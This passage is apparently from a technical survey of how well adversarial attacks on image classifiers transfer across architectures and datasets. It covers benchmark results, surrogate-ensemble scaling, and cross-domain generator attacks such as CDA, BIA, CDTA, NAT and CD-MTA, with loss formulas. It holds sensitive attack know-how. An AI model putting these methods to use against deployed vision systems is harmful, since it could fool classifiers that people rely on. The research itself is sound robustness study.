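Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at a budget of 16/255. For each family, the table lists an early attack and the best-performing one, with untargeted success rates averaged over three CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). ResNet-50 is the default surrogate. The ensemble attacks also use the three CNNs as surrogates, so their CNN results are not black-box.

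| Family | Attack | CNN targets | Transformer targets | ViT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iteration | I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 7.5% |
| Gradient-based | MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% |
| | MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| Input transformation | DIM | 64.8% | 40.5% | 27.5% |
| | OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Feature-level loss | FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% | 12.6% |
| | BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.7% |
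| Modified surrogate | SGM | 64.9% | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| | DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Generator | CDA | 97.8% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| | LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% | 53.5% |
| Ensemble | Plain average | n/a | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| | MBA | n/a | 71.0% | 53.7% |

Attacks that modify the surrogate either change how gradients flow back through the network, as SGM does, or retrain the network, as DRA does. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the direction in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. This makes the gradients depend more on the data and less on the network, so DRA's high scores fit the theory of Ilyas and colleagues.

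The choice of family matters less than the choice of attack within it. Newer attacks are not reliably better, either. VMI-FGSM, an early attack that averages gradients over nearby points, has an average score of 52.7% over all the models in the benchmark, and 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it score lower. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers test a new attack only against weak baselines. (Wang is a co-author of VMI-FGSM, but the numbers support the complaint.)

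The table doesn't account for how much computation each attack uses. Many of the stronger attacks compute gradients for multiple copies of the image at every step, so ten steps of one attack can take far more computation than ten steps of another. A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of gradient computations.

Wang and colleagues also warn that several studies test images whose pixel values are not whole numbers. Saving such an image as an ordinary file rounds the values, which can weaken the perturbation, so they recommend saving the images before testing them.

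Targeted attacks transfer much less well, even with 300 steps instead of ten. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack, produced the chosen label only 19.7% of the time on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. L2T, which learns the best combination of image transformations as it runs, did best overall, with 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. Averaging over several surrogates did not help much by itself. The plain ensemble attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers.

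### The gap between convolutional networks and transformers

Every attack in the table does worse against transformers than against CNNs. The gap is 27 points for momentum and 24 for DIM, but only 4 for OPS. ViT is the hardest to attack of the four transformers in every row.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, give a common explanation for poor transfer between CNNs and transformers. CNNs depend heavily on local textures and edges, so an attack built on a CNN tends to exploit these, while a transformer relies more on relations between distant patches. To address this, they train an attack generator on attention maps from both a VGG network and a ViT. These maps show which parts of an image matter most to a model, and training on both sets leads the generator to concentrate on regions that both architectures are sensitive to.

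Attacks built on a transformer are stronger against CNNs than attacks built on a CNN are against transformers, so a mismatch between the two designs can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also ran attacks with ViT as the surrogate, at the same budget of 16/255. The next table averages a selection of their results over four CNNs (the earlier three and ResNet-50) and the three other transformers.

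| Attack built on ViT | CNN targets | Other transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| FDAP | 53.7% | 46.4% |
| PNAPA | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| TGR | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| LL2S | 84.3% | 85.8% |

These attacks fool CNNs about as often as they fool other transformers, so the CNNs in this benchmark may be easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. That would correspond to a larger target gradient in the analysis by Demontis and colleagues, and it would explain part of the gap in the first table. However, all four attacks were designed for transformers, and the benchmark has no plain momentum attack on ViT to compare with the one on ResNet-50. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the target's vulnerability and how much from the architecture mismatch.

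Transfer may depend on how the target model was trained as well as on its architecture. With ViT as the surrogate, all four attacks in the second table succeed less often on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, by 13 to 26 points, although both are CNNs. Wang and colleagues note that recent public ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. An attack's success rate against ResNet-50 can therefore depend on which weights the researchers downloaded.

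Adversarial training has a larger effect. Against an adversarially trained network, MEF succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the far weaker I-FGSM. Most of that 39.7% may be mistakes the network makes without an attack, since almost no attack scored lower. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* reports that removing one family of architectures from an ensemble of surrogates usually weakened the attack on other families. But removing all the normally trained surrogates hardly affected success against adversarially trained targets, and removing the adversarially trained ones hardly affected success against normally trained targets. An attacker limited to a few surrogates should therefore vary how they were trained before varying their architecture.

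### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use only a few surrogates, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested up to 64 in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They collected public image classifiers from about 26 architecture families, including CNNs and transformers, and drew random ensembles, doubling the size from 1 to 64 models. The seven target models came from the Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt families, none of which was among the surrogates. The attacks were targeted and used 100 images, five possible labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

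For N surrogates, they found that the success rate roughly follows

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log N + C$$

Every doubling of the ensemble adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, if going from one surrogate to two adds 6 points, going from 32 to 64 also adds about 6, but requires 32 more models. The slope α was the same for targets with the same architecture. C also depended on the attack's settings and the chosen label.

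Liu and colleagues report that scaling up the ensemble improved success on ordinary classifiers by more than 30%. In one comparison, their attack made a Swin transformer predict "car" 65% of the time, a ConvNeXt 58% and a ResNeXt 79%. ResNeXt was probably the easiest partly because it is closely related to the ResNets among the surrogates. These rates are high for targeted attacks at half the budget of the 2026 benchmark.

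The formula can only hold over a limited range, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. In the untargeted tests, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to keep the attack from reaching 100% too early. The fit is also looser than "scaling law" may suggest. The mean squared errors they report mean that success rates typically deviate from the formula by 5 to 6 percentage points, and the results for small ensembles varied widely depending on which models they contained.

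The paper's theory treats surrogates as training examples and the target as a test example. If all the models are independent draws from one population, the gap between the attack's average loss on that population and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Liu and colleagues concede that public ImageNet models don't meet this condition and that the theorem does not directly imply the formula. Their 64 surrogates include seven VGGs and eight RegNets, for example, so they are not 64 independent draws.

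The choice of algorithm matters too. With many surrogates, the models' gradients can point in such different directions that their average shrinks towards zero, which stalls ordinary momentum attacks. This problem is called gradient conflict. The success rate of MI-FGSM, a momentum attack, still rose as the ensemble grew, but it did not follow the formula. Liu and colleagues therefore used CWA, which searches for perturbations on which the surrogates' gradients agree, and combined it with random changes to the image's frequencies.

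The 2026 benchmark gives less support for such methods. Wang and colleagues conclude that ensemble attacks with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform plain averaging, and list four examples, including CWA. But in their own untargeted results with four surrogates, only one of the four, AdaEA, beat plain averaging, by 0.3 points. Plain averaging scored 66.8% over all models and CWA 59.7%. Both sets of results could be right if gradient conflict matters little with four surrogates but a great deal with 64.

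Later work mostly qualifies the scaling law. *Seeking Flat Minima* finds that adding surrogates of the same type helps, but that covering distinct types matters more. Liu and colleagues also improved success against adversarially trained targets by more than 20% using only normally trained surrogates. This result is compatible with the finding about distinct types because their ensembles contained no adversarially trained models for comparison. Normally trained surrogates may be useful against adversarially trained targets only when the attacker has no better ones.

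*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) introduces an attack that picks a few surrogate models from a pool at each step. The paper varies the pool from 4 to 40 models but uses only four per step, so with a larger pool the perturbation is optimized against more models over the whole run without increasing the compute per step. The paper also finds that attacks using four surrogates from different families generally transfer better than attacks using four from one family, and that mixing CNNs with transformers does not harm transfer.

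Careful selection can also make up for a small ensemble. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, first drops surrogates whose attacks transfer poorly. It keeps four image encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes, and reports clear gains even with plain averaging. Liu and colleagues drew their ensembles at random, so their curve shows what an attacker can expect without such selection.

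## How can an attack built on one dataset fool a model trained on another?

A bird classifier and a car classifier share no classes, but both detect edges, textures and simple shapes in their early layers. Networks tend to learn similar early features even when their training data differ. An attack that disrupts these features in the surrogate model can therefore disrupt them in the target too, whatever classes the target was trained to recognise.

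CDA, the earliest of the well-known cross-domain attacks, relied on the surrogate's class scores and had only modest success across domains. Later attacks disturb the surrogate's intermediate layers instead. They differ mainly in how the surrogate learned its features and which of those features they disturb.

### CDA: a generator trained on class scores

CDA, the attack from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trains a generator to alter images. The attacker needs a collection of images, which can be unlabelled, and a surrogate classifier whose weights stay fixed. Training repeats four steps:

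1. The generator outputs an altered version of each image in a small batch, with no limit on the changes.
2. A projection brings every pixel value back within the perturbation budget.
3. The surrogate scores both the original image and the projected one.
4. The training algorithm compares the two sets of scores and adjusts the generator to make the surrogate more wrong.

If G is the generator, the projection in step 2 is

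$$x' = \min\big(x + \epsilon, \; \max(G(x), \; x - \epsilon)\big)$$

For example, if a pixel's value is 90, the budget is 10/255 and the generator proposes 200, the projected value is 100. At attack time, the attacker runs only the first two steps, on an image from the target's domain, and does not use the surrogate or its classes.

The new element is the loss in step 4. Let f_s(x) be the surrogate's raw class scores for the clean image, and y the class it predicts. Ordinary cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, would look only at f_s(x'). CDA maximises a relativistic cross-entropy, which looks at how much each score has changed:

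$$L = \text{CE}\big(f_s(x') - f_s(x), \; y\big)$$

Suppose the surrogate scores a clean photograph 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and the altered version 5 and 2. The surrogate still gives "dog" a probability of 95%, so the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the dog score has a size of only 0.05 (1 minus that probability), and this image hardly influences the training. The relativistic loss instead uses the changes in score, which are −1 for "dog" and +1 for "cat". These changes, converted to probabilities in the same way, give "dog" 12%, so the gradient has a size of 0.88.

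Naseer and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to these larger gradients. But their training algorithm, Adam, rescales gradients, so their overall size probably matters less than how much each image contributes relative to the others. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the images that the surrogate classifies most confidently contribute least.

For a generator trained on paintings against a ResNet-152 surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four ImageNet classifiers by 7 to 9 points. The surrogate was also trained on ImageNet, so this test gives little evidence about transfer to other domains. In a supplementary test closer to the cross-domain case, Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet's classes into two halves of 500, trained networks from scratch on each half, and found that the relativistic loss also improved transfer to classes the surrogate had never learned.

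CDA was much weaker against VGG-19 when the pneumonia classifier ChexNet was the surrogate, and even weaker against two other ImageNet models. At a budget of 10/255, the generator trained on chest X-rays changed only 22.0% of ResNet-50's predictions and 20.5% of DenseNet-121's, less than 4 points more than random noise did. A generator trained on comics changed 33.7% and 31.8%. DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three targets to fool even though ChexNet has the same architecture, so sharing an architecture evidently did not make up for the difference in training data.

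### BIA: disturbing the middle layers

In their Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA), Zhang and colleagues keep CDA's generator architecture and projection but replace its loss. They argue that a loss on the final layer overfits to the source domain. An ImageNet classifier's last layers separate 1,000 specific classes, so a perturbation that exploits the boundary between two dog breeds may have no effect on a classifier of house numbers.

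BIA therefore compares the clean and altered images at one intermediate layer of the surrogate. If φ(x) is the layer's output, the generator's parameters θ are chosen to minimise the cosine similarity:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{\phi(x') \cdot \phi(x)}{\|\phi(x')\| \, \|\phi(x)\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they have no overlap. Doubling every activation leaves it at 1, so the generator has to change the pattern of the features to lower the loss, rather than scale them all equally. The formula doesn't use labels or the surrogate's predictions.

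Training the generator takes a single pass through ImageNet's training images. For a VGG-16 surrogate, Zhang and colleagues use the output of the third pooling layer, roughly in the middle of the network. In their experiments, generators trained against shallow or middle layers transferred better to other domains, while those trained against deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet models. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, for example, a shallow layer worked best against classifiers with broad categories, and a middle layer worked best against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft.

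The generator has still only seen ImageNet photographs, so Zhang and colleagues tested two additions, each meant to narrow the gap between domains. Random normalisation changes the images that the surrogate receives in training. An ImageNet classifier normally subtracts a fixed mean μ from each pixel value and divides by a fixed standard deviation σ. BIA first applies

$$RN(x) = \sigma \cdot \frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu$$

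where μ′ and σ′ are random numbers. After the classifier's usual normalisation, σ and μ cancel out and the network's first layer receives (x − μ′)/σ′. Zhang and colleagues draw σ′ from values around 0.75, while the fixed σ is about 0.23, so the surrogate sees images with about 30% of their normal contrast. This variation is useful because datasets differ in contrast as well as in content. The standard deviation of pixel values in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is about half that of ImageNet.

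Ordinary data augmentation did not strengthen the attack as random normalisation did. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, plain BIA left the bird, car and aircraft classifiers with a mean accuracy of 58.7%. Adding random normalisation lowered this to 47.8%, while adding random crops, flips and colour changes weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 62.3%.

Domain-agnostic attention, the other addition, changes how much each part of the image counts. When an ImageNet network receives a photograph of a bird species it has never learned, some of its channels (the separate feature maps that make up a layer's output) still pick out the bird, but others respond to the wrong areas. Averaging over all C channels gives a map A of where they respond together:

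$$A = \frac{\left|\sum_{i} \phi_i(x)\right|}{C}$$

BIA multiplies the features of both images by this map, position by position, before it computes the cosine similarity:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \cos\big(A \odot \phi(x'), \; A \odot \phi(x)\big)$$

The generator therefore improves its training objective most by disturbing places where many channels respond, which tend to be on the object. For one photograph of a car, the response map from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet resembled that from a network trained to classify cars, even though their architectures differ.

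### What the feature loss and the generator each contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested BIA on two groups of datasets. The coarse-grained group has datasets with broad or simple categories: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN. The fine-grained group has datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, each with three target models. The table gives the mean accuracy under attack. All attacks use an ImageNet VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255.

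| Attack | Disturbs | Method | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| PGD | Class scores | Iterative | 74.2% | 84.3% |
| SSP | Features | Iterative | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| CDA | Class scores | Generator | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| BIA | Features | Generator | 59.9% | 51.1% |
| BIA with attention | Features | Generator | 59.7% | 40.7% |
| BIA with random normalisation | Features | Generator | 57.3% | 43.2% |

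SSP is an iterative attack with a feature-level loss, so PGD, SSP, CDA and plain BIA cover the four combinations of loss (class scores or features) and method (iterative or generator). Attacking features instead of class scores seems to strengthen both the iterative attack and the generator, and training a generator instead of optimising each image separately seems to help with either loss. The comparison is only approximate because the attacks differ in other details. DIM, which adds momentum and random resizing to an iterative attack on class scores, left the fine-grained classifiers at 71.5% accuracy, so PGD is weak partly because it lacks such refinements.

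The coarse-grained average hides large differences between datasets. Plain BIA lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%, but on SVHN only from 96.0% to 90.4%. Even random normalisation, the best variant on SVHN, still left accuracy at 88.0%. An attacker who knew nothing about the target's domain could not tell which result to expect.

The choice of surrogate matters about as much as the variant. With DenseNet-169 instead of VGG-16, plain BIA lowered average accuracy on the fine-grained datasets to 29.2%, and BIA with attention lowered it to 20.8%. But this surrogate worked less well on the coarse-grained datasets, where plain BIA left accuracy at 66.7%, slightly higher than CDA's 65.1%. So BIA does not outperform CDA with every surrogate unless the attacker adds random normalisation.

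Using several surrogates can help an attack transfer, but a single well-chosen surrogate can work as well. Zhang and colleagues trained one BIA generator against VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 together. It lowered accuracy on one of the bird classifiers to 29.2%, compared with 53.0% for the generator trained on VGG-16 alone. The generator trained on DenseNet-169 alone reached 29.3% on the same classifier. It also lowered accuracy slightly more than the ensemble did on the matching car classifier, and 9 points more on the aircraft one.

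On CIFAR-10, however, DenseNet-169 left 72.0%, VGG-16 left 57.4% and the ensemble left 55.0%. The ensemble was close to or better than the best single surrogate on most targets in this comparison, which helps an attacker who cannot test which surrogate suits the target.

Attacks also transfer in the opposite direction, from a small specialised dataset to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on 5,794 bird photographs, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. CDA lowered the mean accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 74.2% to 51.0%, plain BIA lowered it to 44.2%, and BIA with attention lowered it to 37.2%. But the bird-trained generator lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 93.8% to 82.6%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker should train on a large dataset such as ImageNet.

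### CDTA: a surrogate trained without labels

The surrogates for BIA are ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so even their middle layers are tuned to ImageNet's classes. Li and colleagues train CDTA's surrogate without labels, reasoning that it then cannot overfit to any classification task. They also return to an iterative attack.

Their surrogate is a ResNet-50 feature extractor, h, trained on ImageNet by a method called SimSiam. For each photograph, SimSiam makes two randomly altered copies, for example with different crops, and trains the network to give both a similar description. Let y₁ and y₂ be the extractor's outputs for the two copies, and z₁ and z₂ the results of passing those outputs through a small extra network. Training maximises

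$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(z_1, y_2) + \cos(z_2, y_1)\big)$$

while treating y₁ and y₂ as constants. If two crops of a flower give similar descriptions, the network must have found something that the crops share, and it has done so without learning the word "flower".

Li and colleagues leave out random alterations that strongly affect colour, such as conversion to greyscale. They also add a spectral pooling layer in front of the network, which splits the image into spatial frequencies, discards the high ones and converts the rest back into an image. The high frequencies carry fine detail, so the network has to learn from larger structures. Li and colleagues use this layer only for training and remove it before the attack.

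To attack an image, CDTA maximises

$$\sum_{l} \frac{\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\|}{\|h_l(x)\|} \; - \; \cos\big(h(x'), h(x)\big)$$

The sum measures how far the perturbation moves the features at several depths of the network. Dividing by the length of the clean features keeps layers with large activations from dominating the sum. The second term rewards making the final description unlike the original one. Each of the 30 steps computes the gradient on a randomly cropped, padded or resized copy of the image, then smooths the resulting change with a Gaussian blur.

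The targets are four architectures trained from scratch on each of four datasets: comic books, flowers, birds and food. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four architectures at a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.2% | 16.8% | 18.3% | 44.7% |
| CDA | 74.4% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 88.5% |
| BIA with attention | 67.6% | 19.0% | 41.3% | 83.5% |
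| BIA with random normalisation | 61.8% | 17.8% | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| CDTA with an ordinary classifier as surrogate | 66.6% | 11.3% | 64.8% | 79.5% |
| CDTA with a plain SimSiam surrogate | 26.1% | 6.7% | 17.8% | 40.9% |
| CDTA | 83.8% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% |

CDTA had the highest average success rate on every dataset, but its rate on flowers was only a third of its rate on comics. Its success also varied by architecture. On birds, CDTA fooled three of the architectures about 90% of the time but Inception-v3 only 54.9%. On flowers, its success ranged from 15.8% on ResNet-34 to 40.0% on VGG-16.

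Li and colleagues don't report the target models' accuracy on clean images, so some of the successes could be images the models would have misclassified without an attack. But such mistakes can't explain the high scores, because they would also count as successes for the weak attacks, and MI-FGSM reached only 18.3% on birds and 44.7% on food.

The ablation results raise doubts about whether training without labels explains CDTA's success, because plain SimSiam, which also trains without labels, was a far worse surrogate than the ordinary classifier on all four datasets. The benefit came only after Li and colleagues changed the random alterations and added spectral pooling. They attribute it to a better balance between sensitivity to shape and to texture, but they do not measure that balance. They also do not test an ordinary classifier trained with spectral pooling, which might have done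 just as well.

The comparison with BIA and CDA is also uncertain. BIA usually beat CDA in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but CDA beat both BIA variants on every dataset in Li and colleagues' tests. One difference is that Li and colleagues blurred the images from both generators to improve their transfer. Naseer and colleagues found that blurring strengthens CDA against adversarially trained targets but weakens it against ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that blurring weakened CDA on average with each of their four surrogates. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, blurring CDA's images raised the coarse-grained classifiers' accuracy from 66.0% to 77.8%.

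Blurring did not necessarily weaken the rival attacks in Li and colleagues' tests, because smoother perturbations may work better against the target models. TI-DIM, which smooths the gradient at every step, fooled the comics classifiers 70.3% of the time, compared with 38.5% for DIM, which doesn't smooth it. On birds, TI-DIM succeeded 49.5% of the time and DIM 22.3%. The two attacks also used different step sizes and numbers of steps, but the gaps in success rate are large. A test with unblurred images is needed to determine how much of CDTA's lead is real.

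Li and colleagues also do not name the surrogate model used to train their BIA generators, which the original researchers had released. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-grained tests, switching only the surrogate changed the result by more than 20 points.

### NAT: one generator per channel

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) start from a weakness of generators trained to disturb a whole layer, which tend to add nearly the same pattern to every image. They examined LTP, which maximises the squared distance between clean and altered features at one layer of VGG-16, and found that it left about 424 of the layer's 512 channels largely unaffected. The eight channels it disturbed most all responded to similar circular textures, and the same circles were visible in the altered images. Such an attack has little to disturb in a target model with no features that respond much to circles.

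NAT, short for Neuron Attack for Transferability, trains a separate generator for each channel. Where φ_j is the output of channel j, the generator for that channel maximises

$$\|\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\|^2$$

Unlike a layer-wide loss, this loss does not let a generator succeed by disturbing whichever channels are easiest. The resulting generators produce visibly different textures.

Nakka and Alahi first train 512 generators on about 3% of ImageNet's training images. At 15 minutes each, this takes 128 hours of computation. They rank the generators by how well each one fools a separate ImageNet model, a DenseNet-121, without using feedback from the real targets. They then train the best 40 on the full training set. The standard attack uses only the top-ranked generator, so it submits one altered image, as BIA does.

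For the cross-domain test, Nakka and Alahi used the same bird, car and aircraft datasets, target architectures, surrogate and budget as Zhang and colleagues. Both teams tested CDA and plain BIA and got nearly identical results, so it is reasonable to compare their other results too. The table again gives the mean accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Nakka and Alahi |
|---|---|---|
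| None | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| CDA | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| BIA | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| LTP | | 50.1% |
| FACL-Attack | | 44.1% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 43.2% | |
| NAT, one image | | 40.9% |
| BIA with attention | 40.7% | |

NAT beats plain BIA by 10 points and FACL-Attack, which adds training on the image's frequencies, by 3. But Nakka and Alahi do not include BIA's attention variant, which had done about as well three years earlier. The 0.3-point difference between NAT and that variant is too small to matter, because the accuracy of individual fine-grained targets typically varied by 0.5 to 2 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated BIA with different random seeds.

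NAT looks like a clear improvement when the surrogate and target are trained on the same dataset, but not yet when their datasets differ. Averaged over 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, it changed 84.0% of predictions, compared with 71.5% for LTP and 64.8% for plain BIA. BIA's variants would probably not close this gap. For example, BIA with random normalisation left ResNet-152 with an accuracy of 31.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while NAT changed 89.1% of that network's predictions.

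Nakka and Alahi also report mean accuracies on the fine-grained targets of 18.0% with 10 altered versions of each image and 12.4% with 40. An attack on an image counts as successful if any version fools the target. These figures are not comparable with the others in the table, because an attacker who can submit only one version would need to know in advance which one will work, or send queries to find out. The figures do show that the generators exploit different weaknesses, since 40 copies of the same attack would do no better than one.

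### CD-MTA: targeted attacks on unfamiliar classes

BIA, CDTA and NAT only push the image's features away from their original values. A targeted attack has to move them toward features of a chosen class, which are hard to specify if the surrogate has never learned that class.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks avoided this problem by training the generator with a surrogate model that had been trained on the target model's dataset. These attacks were cross-domain only in the looser sense that the generator's images came from a different dataset. Some also used images from the supposedly unknown dataset to learn what its classes look like.

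The CD-MTA attack specifies the desired class with an example picture. To make a bird classifier label a photograph of a gull as a sparrow, the attacker gives the generator both that photograph and a picture of a sparrow. The generator's encoder turns both pictures into features. A module then injects the sparrow's features into the gull's while keeping track of their positions, and a decoder turns the result into a perturbation. The last steps are blurring and projection onto the budget.

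During training, the main loss compares the altered image x′ with the example picture x_t at an intermediate layer of the surrogate:

$$L_{feat} = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(x'), \phi(x_t)\big)$$

BIA minimises the similarity between the altered image and the original, whereas CD-MTA maximises the similarity between the altered image and the picture of the desired class. A second loss does the same with the features from the generator's own encoder E:

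$$L_{fr} = 1 - \cos\big(E(x'), E(x_t)\big)$$

The total loss is 10 L_feat + L_fr. Neither term involves a class, so the attacker can use a picture of something that wasn't in the training data. Gonçalves and colleagues train the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and test it on the other 800 and on the seven datasets from BIA's experiments.

CD-MTA succeeded much less often when the target model was trained on a different dataset than when only the classes were new. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it made an ImageNet ResNet-50 predict the chosen unseen class 30.0% of the time. Against ResNet-50 classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, the rate fell to 6.3%, 6.4% and 4.8%. Using DenseNet-121 as the surrogate raised those three rates to 12.8%, 16.3% and 12.4%.

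Across all surrogates and fine-grained targets, success rates ranged from 4.8% to 21.1%. These rates are low, but random guessing would be right only about 0.5% of the time among 200 bird species or 196 car models, and 1% among 100 types of aircraft. Gonçalves and colleagues tested two earlier attacks, CGNC and GAKer, which never exceeded 2%. None of the attacks had access to the target's dataset, but CGNC and GAKer depend on class information that was unavailable in this test.

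The evidence is weaker on datasets with only ten classes, where random guessing would give 10%. CD-MTA scored 9.0% to 13.1% on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% to 6.7% on STL-10. It did better on SVHN, at 15.7% to 19.3%, although SVHN was among the hardest datasets for BIA's untargeted attack.

CD-MTA removes the target's data from training, but the attacker must still know that the target recognises sparrows and have a picture of one, which is more than the strict cross-domain setting allows. Inkawhich and colleagues' targeted attack also requires the names of the target's classes, but it matches them to the surrogate's by querying the target, where CD-MTA uses a picture instead.

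## Why do some attacks cross domains easily and others hardly at all?

The same attack can reduce accuracy much more in one domain than in another. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a BIA generator on ImageNet, with VGG-16 as the surrogate model and random normalisation added. The attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.0% to 88.0% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

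No published experiment fully explains why some attacks cross domains more easily than others. The strongest evidence is for shared pretraining. Attacks often transfer much better if the surrogate and target started from the same public weights. The number of classes and image resolution probably matter too. Similarity between the surrogate's and target's images predicts transfer surprisingly poorly.

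### What differs between the targets

The table shows what share of its clean accuracy each target lost to plain BIA at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Both generators were trained on ImageNet photographs, but with different surrogates.

| Target | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66% | 91% |
| Aircraft, ResNet-50 | 69% | 91% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 58% | 90% |
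| Birds, ResNet-50 | 63% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 23% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 10% |
| SVHN | 6% | 10% |

For the ResNet-50 targets, the generators degraded the aircraft and car classifiers about as much as the ImageNet classifier. The large gaps are among the four datasets in the lower half.

Image size and pixel normalisation do not explain these gaps, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the same size, and Zhang and colleagues report that both classifiers normalise pixel values in the same way. SVHN's low contrast does not explain them either. It should, if anything, make SVHN easier to attack, because a change of 10/255 is larger relative to the contrast of the image.

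Image content may explain why the attack transferred better to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, since CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, which are common in ImageNet, while SVHN shows digits. But content doesn't easily explain why the attack transferred almost as poorly to STL-10 as to SVHN, because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Resolution may explain why STL-10 and CIFAR-10 differ, since STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels instead of 32 by 32, but it can't explain why CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ, since their images are the same size.

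The number of classes probably also matters. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its classifier lost far more accuracy. When many classes resemble each other, a smaller change is enough to cause a misclassification. That would also apply to the 100 types of aircraft and 196 car models, so their fine labels may have partly made up for the attacks being weaker in a new domain.

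How well an attack crosses domains depends partly on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 33 points more than the SVHN classifier, but with DenseNet-169 it lost only 13 points more. Differences between the two datasets alone would not explain this change.

Zhang and colleagues also omit a basic control, which is to test how the targets respond to random noise of the same size. Such noise changed almost a quarter of VGG-19's predictions in the CDA experiments. The CIFAR-10 classifier may be sensitive to any disturbance, and some of the small loss on SVHN may not be due to the attack.

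### Separating architecture from training data

Most cross-domain experiments change the architecture and the training data together. Separating their effects takes a two-by-two design, with four measurements of the same attack at the same budget. Let S(a, d) be the success rate, where a is 1 if the two models' architectures match and 0 if they differ, and d is 1 if their training data match and 0 if they differ. The costs of changing one or the other are then

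$$\text{architecture: } S(1,1) - S(0,1), \qquad \text{data: } S(1,1) - S(1,0)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time when the surrogate and target models share the same architecture and training data, 60% when only the architecture differs, 70% when only the data differs, and 50% when both differ. Changing the architecture lowers the success rate by 30 points and changing the data lowers it by 20, but changing both lowers it by only 40, less than the sum of the two. Because the effects overlap, we can't tell from an experiment that changes both how much each contributed.

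The comparison is fair only if other things stay the same, including the number of classes, the image size and the starting weights. In the cell where everything matches, the surrogate and target must still be separately trained networks, or the attack is white-box. Each cell also needs a random-noise baseline.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) come closest to this design in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and metastases in lymph-node tissue. For each task, they split the development data by patient into two equal halves. They trained the target on one half and the surrogate on either the same half or the other. All models in this test started from random weights.

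They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the attack has made the model rank healthy images above diseased ones more often than not. Their perturbation budget corresponds to about 2.6/255, a quarter of BIA's.

With the same training data, an attack from the same architecture lowered the AUC on retinas from 0.86 to 0.44, and an attack from the other architecture lowered it to 0.55. On X-rays, the two attacks lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.64, respectively, and on tissue from 0.87 to 0.41 and 0.71. Architecture therefore mattered most on tissue.

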